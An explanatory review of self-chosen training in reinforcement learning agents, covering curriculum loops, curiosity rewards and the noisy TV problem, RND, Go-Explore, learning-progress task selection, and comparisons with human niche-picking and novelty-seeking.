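# Self-chosen training in reinforcement learning agents and whether it makes them specialize

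## How an agent can choose what it learns from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It learns from the results of its own actions rather than from examples labelled with the right answer, so what it learns next depends partly on what it has already learned.

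Engineers have strengthened that dependence on purpose in many systems. They have built agents that seek surprises, programs that pick an agent's next task based on its past scores, game-playing programs that practise against copies of themselves, and language models that write the problems they then train on. The training in all of these is self-chosen in the sense that the agent's state helps determine what it trains on, whether or not the agent intends this. Such an agent might become good at many things, because it can keep moving to whatever it is ready to learn. It might also specialize, as people do when they choose work and company that suit them, or spend its time on things that teach it nothing.

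### Reinforcement learning in outline

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the standard formalism, a task has five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, the reward function, and the distribution of starting states. For a robot in a maze, these would be its possible positions, its moves, the effect of each move given the walls, a point for reaching the exit, and the places where a trial may begin. Changing any of the five makes a different task. A curriculum is the sequence of tasks or experiences an agent trains on, so the robot's curriculum can vary the walls, the goals or the starting points.

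In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights a little after each batch of experience. The same weights usually serve every task the agent faces, so an update that improves one task also alters behaviour on the others. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an early account of a program that picks tasks for a learning network, describes it as crucial that the program return to tasks the network is starting to forget. A narrow curriculum can therefore improve or erode skills the agent is not practising, whereas with a separate network for each task it would only take training time away from them. The list of tasks alone is not enough to predict which skills will improve and which will erode.

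On-policy learning uses only data from the agent's current policy, while off-policy methods can also use data from other sources, such as a store of older experience. An on-policy agent's choices therefore determine what it can learn from. If an on-policy maze robot has learned to turn left at every junction, it collects no data about the corridors on the right and cannot correct a mistaken estimate of them until it tries one. Agents therefore need some exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best.

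Language models now learn in the same way, with text as the action and the model as the policy. In the usual procedure, described in *ReSyn* (2026), each question comes with a verifier, a program that checks answers. The model writes several answers, the verifier returns 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, and an update to the weights makes the correct answers more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), typical verifiers run unit tests on code or compare a mathematical answer with the known one.

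A common version of the update scores each answer against the others in its group, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update pushes the model toward the correct answers. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies the all-wrong case as a basic limitation of the method, because there is no useful learning signal without a single correct sample. So even when people have fixed the list of problems, the model's current ability determines which ones it can learn from.

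### The selection loop

Self-chosen training is a loop. Something selects a task or an experience, the agent acts in it, and the reward changes the agent's weights. The changed agent then affects the next selection. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes the selecting step as a function that takes information about past interactions and returns a task. The designer tries to find the function that gives the best performance on a set of target tasks after a fixed amount of training. The target tasks can differ from those in the curriculum.

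*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes a system for mathematics that pairs a proposer, which writes problems, with a solver, which learns by attempting them. The solver tries each new problem several times, and a majority vote over its answers gives an estimate of how solvable the problem is. The proposer earns reward only if that estimate lies between 50 and 90 per cent, and earns the most at 75 per cent. The solver trains on problems that pass the difficulty filter. As the solver improves, a problem that was at 75 per cent may rise to 95 and no longer earn reward, so the proposer has to write different ones. Each new proposer also starts as a copy of the latest solver. The solver's progress therefore affects which problems come next through both the difficulty estimate and the proposer's own weights. The proposer's choices in turn limit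 what the solver can learn, because "a solver cannot learn strategies it is never prompted to exercise" (Mishra, 2026).

In other systems, something else selects what the agent learns from. The simplest selector is the agent's own behaviour, as with the robot that only turns left. Portelas and colleagues do not count this as automatic curriculum learning, because the shift in the data is a by-product and no mechanism is designed to organize it. That exclusion makes sense for a survey of methods, but it matters less for specialization, because the agent's skills affect what it experiences whether or not anyone designed them to.

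An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, for instance for surprise. It draws the agent toward parts of the world it cannot yet predict, and as the agent learns to predict them, the reward shifts to other parts. A task picker chooses from an existing list, such as a set of mazes, and often picks tasks on which the agent's success is changing. An environment designer creates new tasks by setting the parameters of a program that generates terrain or levels. In self-play, what the agent learns from depends on its opponent, which is often a present or past version of the agent. Portelas and colleagues treat each opponent as a separate task, because the same move can lead to a different next state depending on how the opponent responds.

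The last selector is a model that writes problems, as in Mishra's system. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this the closest existing approach to an autonomous curriculum and finds that it works very well when a program can check the answers.

These arrangements differ in how much of the choosing the learner does. A curious agent goes to surprising places itself. A task picker is a separate program that selects tasks based on the agent's scores, so the agent influences the choice only through its performance. When models write the problems, it is hard to say how much the learner chooses, because the proposer and solver may share weights or one may be derived from the other.

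### What people do: niche-picking and the corresponsive principle

Niche-picking is the tendency of people to choose surroundings that suit their inherited dispositions. The term comes from *How People Make Their Own Environments* (Scarr and McCartney, 1983), which distinguishes three ways a person's genes become correlated with their experience. In the passive form, parents give a child both its genes and a home that reflects them. In the evocative form, the child's traits draw responses from other people, as when a cheerful baby gets more smiles or a college admits an applicant with good marks. The active form is niche-picking, in which people "seek out environments they find compatible and stimulating", for example in sports, scholarship or friendship. Scarr and McCartney expected the passive form to weaken and the active form to grow from infancy to adolescence, as children gain opportunities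 outside the family. They considered the active form the most powerful. A task picker that responds to an agent's scores is nearer to the evocative form, while an agent that follows its own intrinsic reward is nearer to the active one.

The corresponsive principle predicts that the most likely effect of an experience is to deepen the traits that led the person into it. Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003), in *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood*, use it to link selection, in which people enter environments that match their traits, with influence, in which environments change people. If socially dominant people tend to take high-status jobs, those jobs should change their dominance more than their other traits. Roberts and colleagues, who tested the idea on young adults in New Zealand, explain that a fitting experience feels rewarding and so reinforces the disposition,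 whereas a shy person in a sales job will try to get out of it. Clark, Durbin and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and peer groups in adolescence*, argue that this widens the differences between teenagers, because impulsive teenagers who choose impulsive friends become more impulsive.

*Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood* (Beam and Sharp, 2024) distinguishes the corresponsive principle, under which the exchange between people and their surroundings intensifies traits, from niche-picking, under which that exchange only maintains them.

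### Three conditions for a true analogue

The comparison with people applies literally to an artificial agent only if an initial difference influences which experiences the agent chooses, those experiences increase that same difference, and the difference lasts.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. If a selector gives every agent the same tasks, the agents' initial differences don't affect what they train on. If it always assigns an agent's weakest task, the initial differences do affect the choice, but training then shrinks them. The change may also not last. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2017), in *Theoretical Concepts in the Genetics of Personality Development*, give the example of someone who acts more open to new experience during a summer abroad and returns to their usual level soon after coming home. An agent's change is similarly temporary if its lead on one task vanishes when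 the curriculum moves on.

A small model shows how the conditions fit together. Suppose an agent divides its practice between tasks A and B and has a lead of g on A. It gives A a share of ½ + kg of its practice and B the rest, so that k measures how strongly choice follows the existing lead. Practice adds skill at a rate c, and a fraction d of the lead fades in each round. A receives 2kg more practice than B, and the lead after one round is therefore

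g × (1 − d + 2ck).

If 2ck is greater than d, the lead grows until B gets no practice. If k is zero, the agent's choices don't depend on the lead, and the lead fades. If k is negative, as with the picker that assigns the weakest task, the lead fades faster. If 2ck equals d, the agent's choices hold the lead steady, which is niche-picking in Beam and Sharp's sense. Tucker-Drob and Briley think human choices may work this way, keeping genetic differences from fading but not strengthening them. The model leaves out the effects of shared weights, through which practice on A may help or harm B directly.

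Steady maintenance is a reason to apply the second condition strictly. An agent that keeps a difference it started with may look as if it made itself a specialist, even though its choices did not increase that difference.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

An agent that spends most of its time on one kind of task may be in any of four situations, including ordered progress and specialization. In ordered progress, the agent works on one task until it has learned it, then moves on to the next. For example, a robot that starts close to its goal and then from farther and farther away has a narrow curriculum on any given day but a broad one over the whole of training. Specialization here means a lasting unevenness in what an agent practises and does well, compared with what it could have learned. An agent without a camera that fails at visual tasks is limited rather than specialized,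 because it could not have learned them.

The agent may instead be stuck on a distractor, something that keeps attracting practice but yields no skill, such as a screen of random images for an agent that earns reward for surprise. Or its curriculum may have collapsed, meaning that the tasks it generates for itself have shrunk to a few kinds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how this can happen in language models when, without outside correction, the proposer favours clean, familiar tasks that resemble its original training text and neglects rare, demanding ones. Collapse refers only to the tasks, so it does not imply that the learner has specialized. A collapsed curriculum can produce a specialist, but it can also produce a solver that has stopped improving at anything because it can learn nothing more from the few remaining problems.

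Three measurements help to separate the four outcomes. The table gives the pattern to expect from each.

| Outcome | Spread of practice over tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Runs that start alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered progress | Narrow at any moment, broad over the whole of training | Rises across the range | Similar final skills, perhaps in a different order |
| Specialization | Uneven for good | High near the practised tasks, lower on others the agent could have learned | Different strengths if chance decides, the same strength if a shared bias does |
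| Capture by a distractor | Concentrated on one source | Little or no gain | Depends on which runs meet the distractor |
| Curriculum collapse | Shrinks to a few kinds of task | Gains slow down or stop | The same few kinds if the reward favours them |

When tasks come from a list, it is easy to measure how evenly an agent spreads its practice across them. A common measure is entropy, which is zero when all practice goes to one task and highest when every task gets an equal share. Variety is harder to measure in problems written in ordinary language, because a proposer can change the names and numbers in a question without changing what it takes to solve it. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that standard diversity measures fail to detect proposers settling on a few templates, and *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the resulting appearance of variety a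 "diversity illusion".

Mishra compares problems by meaning rather than wording. He used a separate language model to turn about 12,500 competition problems into lists of numbers that place similar problems close together, then divided the resulting space into 128 regions. Each new problem counts as a visit to the nearest region. Practice spread evenly across the regions would have an entropy of 7 bits, and practice in a single region would have an entropy of 0. The tally reflects recent practice more than the whole of training, because older visits lose 1 per cent of their weight with every batch and count for half after about 69 batches. The regions also come from one collection of problems, so a kind of problem absent from that collection is still assigned to the nearest region and not counted as new.

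Success on tasks held out of training shows whether practice has produced skill. The test needs a separate score for each kind of task, because an agent that solves half the problems of every kind has the same average as one that solves all the problems of half the kinds, though only the second is uneven. It also needs some evidence that the agent could have learned the tasks it fails, such as the scores of an identical agent trained on an even mixture. Repeating the test after further balanced training would show whether the unevenness lasts.

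For the remaining measurement, researchers train several copies of an agent from the same weights and change only the random numbers that affect its actions and tasks. If the copies end up with different strengths, small chance differences early in training have grown. If they all end up with the same strength, the cause is something they share, such as the starting weights, the reward or the environment. Scarr and McCartney's theory about humans suggests the second result, because it predicts that identical twins will pick similar niches even when they grow up in different homes. Divergence among identical copies is therefore evidence that the loop amplifies chance, but it does not by itself show that a disposition steered the choice. To test that, researchers would have to give agents known differences at the start and see whether their choices reflect those differences.

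## Rewards for surprise and the pull of random noise

An agent can steer its own experience if it earns a reward whenever the world surprises it. Besides its policy, such an agent has a model of the world, usually another neural network, which takes the current state and an action and predicts what will follow. The intrinsic reward is the prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this form:

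r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The function φ turns the image of s′ into a shorter list of numbers, f is the model's prediction of that list, and the reward is the sum of the squared differences between the two. If the agent also has a task, designers usually multiply this reward by a weight and add it to the task reward.

Prediction errors are large where the model has trained on few similar examples and shrink as it trains on more, so the reward keeps pushing the agent toward unfamiliar places. In the earlier small model of practice, this makes k negative, because a lead in one area lowers the reward for practising there. In a world without randomness, a reward for prediction error should therefore lead to ordered progress and discourage specialization.

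Irreducible noise breaks this pattern. Suppose the next state is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the expected error into noise (the spread of the outcomes themselves), bias (the model's systematic error) and variance (the error that depends on which examples the model has seen). More experience shrinks the variance, so an exploring agent should seek situations where the variance is high. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large even when there is nothing left to learn.

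A deterministic world can also cause this trouble. Burda and colleagues point out that prediction error stays high if the model is too simple or if the agent cannot see what determines the outcome. An ambiguous question may have the same effect on a language model that trains on problems it wrote itself.

### A learnable room and a noisy screen

Suppose an agent can visit either a room or a screen of random images. Its prediction error in the room is 1.0 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. Its error at the screen is always 0.8. If the agent's reward is its prediction error, it visits the room first, where the error is higher. The next visit to the room would earn only 0.5, so the agent moves to the screen and stays there, although it could still learn more in the room.

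Now let the agent earn the fall in error, which is the definition of learning progress when the thing being learned is a model of the world:

learning progress = error before an update − error after it

The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for the first fall in error in the room and 0.25 for the second. It gets no reward from the screen, so it stays in the room until the falls become too small to matter. It still has to look at the screen more than once, because a single look cannot show whether the error is falling.

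In practice, the error at a noisy screen varies from one look to the next. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.7 and back to 0.9, the agent sees progress of 0.2 and then of −0.2. These cancel out over many looks, but an agent that relied on a single comparison would again be drawn to noise. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the size of the change should count, whatever its direction. A sudden rise in error, for instance after the world has changed, would then also attract the agent. But 0.2 and −0.2 would no longer cancel, so the agent would have to average out the noise before taking the difference.

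### From Schmidhuber to random network distillation

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace both rewards to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One used prediction errors directly as rewards. The other rewarded decreases in error over time to address the problem with randomness. This second approach was hard to use with large networks. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe measures of improvement as computationally demanding and difficult to scale.

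Prediction error scaled better. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them the game score or a signal that a game had ended. The agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when φ was trained to pick out what the agent's actions affect, and in 70 per cent when φ was a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros. an agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that players tend to score points as they see new things. Dying also sends the player back to a familiar start, which the agent already predicts well, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to stay alive. The link between surprise and score is not reliable, and in some games the agents did worse than random play.

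Noise caused no visible trouble in these games, so the researchers built a test where it would. They used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, which is the best-known form of the noisy TV problem. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, so the noise was more a severe delay than a permanent trap. The reward at the end of the maze may have helped those agents escape.

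Random network distillation, or RND, changes what the agent has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to produce the same list for the images the agent has seen, and its error is the intrinsic reward. The error is high for unfamiliar images and falls with repetition. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so a coin toss is no longer a problem. The agent only has to predict the target's output for the side it sees, not which side will come up.

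Burda and colleagues tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise moves to get from one reward to the next. They used "sticky actions", a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move. The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. A second agent, which differed only in predicting the next state, averaged 400. It went back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step at the boundary would take it across. An agent with no intrinsic reward scored 2,497, so on this game an intrinsic reward that responded to noise was worse than no intrinsic reward.

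The same experiments give some evidence on specialization. When Burda and colleagues removed the game score from training, four of five RND agents reached a best score of 6,700, but the agents did not keep scoring at that level because they had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it became predictable. Agents that did receive the score first collected the points they could reliably get, then settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, the habit comes from the rarity of those states rather than from practice deepening an early strength.

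The RND agent also seldom finished the first level of the game, which requires a player to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening others. The agent seldom saved the keys because the distant novelty was too small an incentive. A screen that never repeats itself can still keep the agent watching, because the second network has not trained on the new images.

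### Noise that the agent can trigger

Noise that appears regardless of what the agent does adds about the same reward to every action. It can obscure the useful differences between actions, but it does not favour any one of them. Noise in a fixed place is worse, because the agent can go there and stay. If an action produces noise, the agent can get the reward in one step from anywhere. An on-policy agent that has learned to repeat that action then collects little except noise, so it gets no data from which it could learn to stop.

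Noise that the agent triggers also gets past a filter that works against passive noise. Some agents compute φ with a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive states. Such a network can ignore leaves moving in the wind, because they carry no information about the agent's actions. Static that follows a button press does carry such information, so training encourages the network to keep it. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the channel-changing action in the nine-room maze exposed this weakness and motivated RND.

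In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) compared kinds of noise in one small maze. They counted how many of four markers, each behind an obstacle, an agent reached. Their baseline, BYOL-Explore, rewards errors in predicting a learned summary of the next observation. Without noise, it reached all four markers. When the obstacles moved at random, it rarely got beyond the first two. When doing nothing produced a layer of random pixels, it kept doing nothing. RND explored the whole maze despite the moving obstacles but did much worse with the triggered pixels. When passive noise appears on a quarter of frames, an agent is still sure to see the maze clearly most of the time. Jarrett and colleagues point out that triggered noise removes that guarantee.

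### Subtracting the noise that the agent expects

Mavor-Parker and colleagues still reward prediction error, but subtract the part that the agent can recognize as noise. Their model predicts the next state and estimates how widely the outcome will vary around that prediction. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the estimated variance. In the screen example, a model that had learned to expect a variance of 0.8 would subtract 0.8 from a squared error of 0.8, leaving no reward. During training, a large variance estimate reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but carries a penalty of its own, so the model cannot simply label everything as noise.

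Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states once this action was available, while the new agent was almost unaffected. The new agent also beat RND in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when an action replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. Without the photographs, RND did better, partly because the new method builds on predicting raw pixels, which is a weak starting point.

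The extra output adds little computation, but the noise is hard to estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will cleanly separate noise from ignorance, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent needs them most. The model also needs many noisy examples before it can identify noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured that delay on pairs of handwritten digits, some with a predictable second digit and some with a random one. The subtraction method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding either kind of pair, and until then it rewarded the two kinds by different amounts.

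### Judging a surprise in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues propose rewarding an agent only for the part of an outcome that remains unexplained in hindsight. Their opening example is a player who bets that a die will show six and loses. She could not have predicted the loss, but she can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which fully explains it. Someone who did not know the rules could not make this inference.

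After each step, a network called the generator takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a code for the random part of the outcome. Another network, the reconstructor, reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this code. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty if the code depends on the state and action. Without the penalty, the generator could copy the whole outcome into the code, so reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would earn no reward for real discoveries. A third network, the critic, estimates the penalty by learning to match codes to steps. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward goes to zero, even in a random world, if the networks can represent that world and reach their optimal weights.

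In the small maze, this agent did as well with triggered noise as without any. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no game score, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the protection did not reduce exploration there, but it does require training extra networks alongside the agent. The gains are large but the evidence is limited, with three runs per condition in these tests and one run per game in a wider comparison on ten Atari games.

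One of their tests, on the Atari game *Bank Heist*, is hard to interpret. The game has a built-in noisy TV, since banks reappear at random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and comes back, and the car can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by the game score and found the hindsight agent far ahead. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an agent fixated on this randomness can score highly, because banks sometimes reappear right on top of its car. They also found that the share of the maze the car covered fell sharply as the score rose, so coverage is a better measure of exploration in this game than score.

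### Rewarding improvement in the model

Hou and colleagues return to the 1991 idea with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. After each update of the world model, a second network learns to predict the previous version's error in a given situation. The reward is this predicted old error minus the new error, both on a logarithmic scale. On the noisy screen, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. In the learnable room, each halving of the error earns the agent the same reward, about 0.69, until the error stops falling.

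The second network is meant to handle the fluctuations described above. Hou and colleagues show that a comparison with one particular old model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. A comparison with the expected old error cannot, under their assumptions, which include noise that follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step. In the test with handwritten digits, rewards for both the predictable and the random pairs reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for subtraction.

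They also compared methods in a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the average coverage over five runs.

| Source of the intrinsic reward | Without noise | With triggered noise |
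|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least performance to noise, but it was not the best explorer without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because its runs varied by about 15 points around their average. In a three-room maze, it likewise covered the most ground with a noisy wall and with triggered noise, but came slightly behind a rival when there was no noise. It came first in four of six Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while its rivals needed at least 40 million.

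Rewarding learning progress takes about as much computation as the subtraction method and less than training several world models. A deeper limitation of the reward is that an agent makes no more progress on something it lacks the earlier skills to learn than it does on static. It will therefore leave both alone, and may miss a subject it could have learned with a longer effort. An agent can also use learning progress to choose among whole tasks, where this limitation matters more for specialization.

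### Losing the way back to a frontier

Intrinsic rewards can fail even without noise. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe a problem they call detachment, which arises because an agent uses up novelty as it explores. For example, an agent starts each trial between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east one, finds plenty of novelty there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds rewards, but the agent has already used up those on the path to it. The network has probably also forgotten the route while training on the east maze.

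A related failure, derailment, happens while an agent is still trying to return. If the way back takes a long, exact series of moves, the random moves that most agents make to explore will usually take the agent off that route before it arrives.

Detachment can leave two agents that started alike with very different experience. This resembles early specialization, except that the agent in the example learned the east maze by chance, not because it was good at it, and the reward gives it no reason to keep practising there once the maze is familiar.

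Ecoffet and colleagues' method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached. It shrinks each game image to an 11-by-8 grid of grey squares and treats images with the same grid as one place, or cell. It then picks a cell from the archive, returns there without making random moves, explores from that point and adds any new cells it finds. It prefers promising cells, such as those it has seldom visited, but every cell keeps some chance of selection. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without any game-specific knowledge, while the best methods based on intrinsic rewards averaged about 11,500.

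A later experiment separates the effect of returning from that of seeking novelty. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) had a simulated robot arm pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, with a reward only for the correct shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four. A comparison agent used the same division into cells and earned a bonus for rarely visited ones, but had no archive to return to. It never earned the shelf reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It was rewarded for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment.

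Go-Explore's gain depends on being able to return to earlier states. In most of these experiments it did so by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible in the physical world. It then needed a second phase of training to turn the recorded moves into a policy that could cope with randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to return to earlier states by itself and can handle randomness throughout. A noisy TV that showed a different picture each time could still fill the archive with new cells, unless the designer defined cells by something like the agent's position.

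### Are people drawn to randomness too?

Researchers have often assumed that people are not distracted by the noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested this with a human version of the task. Participants saw a picture and clicked one of three discs to move to another picture. A fixed path led to a prize, but participants could leave it for a region of 50 pictures, where two of the three discs led to another of the 50 at random. Participants had to reach a prize five times. They knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person could reach only one of them.

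The 57 people in the analysis kept going into the random region. Those who had found the 2-franc prize had a good reason to look for something better. By the last round they could have worked out that the region led nowhere, but they searched it for just as long as they had in the second. Some people who already had the 4-franc prize also went in, though they had nothing to gain. Confusion does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the entire route to the prize.

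Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted several learning programs to the participants' choices. A program that sought novelty, meaning states it had rarely visited, matched these choices better than programs that sought surprise or information. The program has about 30 adjustable values, and the researchers treat it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of the mind. They compare their random region to switching television channels or scrolling through videos, rather than to watching grey static. People were drawn to a supply of new pictures that they could call up themselves, which is close to the triggered noise that gives artificial agents the most trouble.

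People's goals also affect how much time they spend on random noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people divided 250 trials among four guessing games about what cartoon monsters like to eat. Three games had rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth had random answers. People told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 36.9 per cent of their trials on the random game, compared with an even share of 25 per cent. People who could play however they liked spent 23.4 per cent on it and favoured the easiest game, at 33 per cent. Those trying to learn probably chose the random game more often because poor results look the same whether a task is hard or impossible.

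Even so, Ten and colleagues found that the models that best predicted people's choices included both learning progress and the share of correct answers. Poli, Meyer and colleagues report something similar in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, which used noisy but learnable sequences. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. Neither result contradicts the finding about novelty, because the tasks differed. People still searching for a prize have reason to go where they have not been. *Novelty is not surprise*, an experiment on a similar search, also found that novelty best explained people's choices, and suggests that seeking uncertainty might make more sense for someone whose goal is an accurate map.

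## Choosing tasks by learning progress, and why identical learners diverge

An agent that works on whole tasks can use learning progress to decide what to practise. It records how often it succeeds at each task and gives most of its time to the tasks whose success rates are changing fastest. It spends little time on mastered tasks, whose success rates stay near 1, or on impossible ones, whose rates stay near 0. It should therefore progress through the tasks in order. But the agent estimates its success rates from its own attempts, some of which succeed by luck, so two copies of the same agent may practise different tasks.

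### From success rates to a choice of task

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent of this kind that controlled a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table in front of it. Its four tasks were to reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a target on the table, lift a cube to a target in the air, and stack one cube on the other. The agent used one neural network for all four tasks, with the current task and target as part of the network's input.

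In a tenth of its attempts, the agent tests itself on a random task without making exploratory moves. Its competence on task i after n tests is its success rate over the last l of them:

Cᵢ(n) = (successes in the last l tests) / l

Its learning progress compares those tests with the l tests before them:

LPᵢ(n) = Cᵢ(n) − Cᵢ(n − l)

The agent then chooses task i with probability

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LPₙ|), with the sum running over all N tasks.

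The agent spreads a random share of its practice, ε, evenly over the tasks, which lets it notice when a task that used to be too hard has become learnable. Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, the agent favors a task whose success rate is falling as much as one whose success rate is rising equally fast. Colas and colleagues set ε to 0.4 and l to 300.

The agent uses the same probabilities to choose which tasks to learn from its stored experience. If a task has a probability of 0.6, about 60 per cent of each training batch goes to that task. Because the agent learns off-policy, it can reuse a stored attempt at one task to learn another, or treat the place where a cube ended up as if it had been the target.

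Suppose ε is 0.2 and progress on reaching, pushing, lifting and stacking is 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.20. The random share gives each task a probability of 0.2/4 = 0.05. Lifting gets a further 0.8 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.40, which brings it to 0.45. Pushing and stacking each end up at 0.25, and reaching stays at 0.05.

A few lucky successes could produce these numbers. If the agent has never lifted or stacked a cube and uses a window of 20 tests, two successes at lifting give progress of 0.10 and one success at stacking gives 0.05. An identical agent could happen to succeed once at lifting and twice at stacking.

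| Task | Progress, first agent | Share of practice | Progress, second agent | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Push | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Lift | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Stack | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

At these rates, the first agent would lift about 450 times and stack about 250 times in its next 1,000 attempts, and the second would do the reverse. If an agent's true success rate is 5 per cent on both tasks, its success counts over 20 tests of each will differ about 69 per cent of the time by luck alone. A longer window reduces the effect of luck but makes the agent slower to notice real changes. With 300 tests, the typical chance error in a 5 per cent success rate falls from about 5 percentage points to about 1.

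### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, had already seen learners with the same program take different paths. They put an AIBO, a dog-shaped robot made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or look at. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. It chose where to look, how hard and at what angle to bash, and how deeply to crouch. Its three sensors registered whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot started with no knowledge of how its actions affected its sensors, and random actions rarely had any effect on the toys.

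The robot learned to predict what its sensors would register after each action, and it had no list of tasks. At first the program treated all situations as a single region. When a region had accumulated enough examples, the program split it in two so that the outcomes within each part were as alike as possible. Each region had its own predictor and its own record of errors. Progress meant a fall in a region's average prediction error, rather than greater success at a task. The robot usually chose the action expected to bring the most progress, but typically acted at random 35 per cent of the time.

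In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, the robot began with random actions and then spent a while only turning its head. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, without aiming either action at the right toy. It then kept looking around one of the toys, learning how the toy came in and out of view. Later it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could bash. The order roughly followed the number of settings each action involved: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

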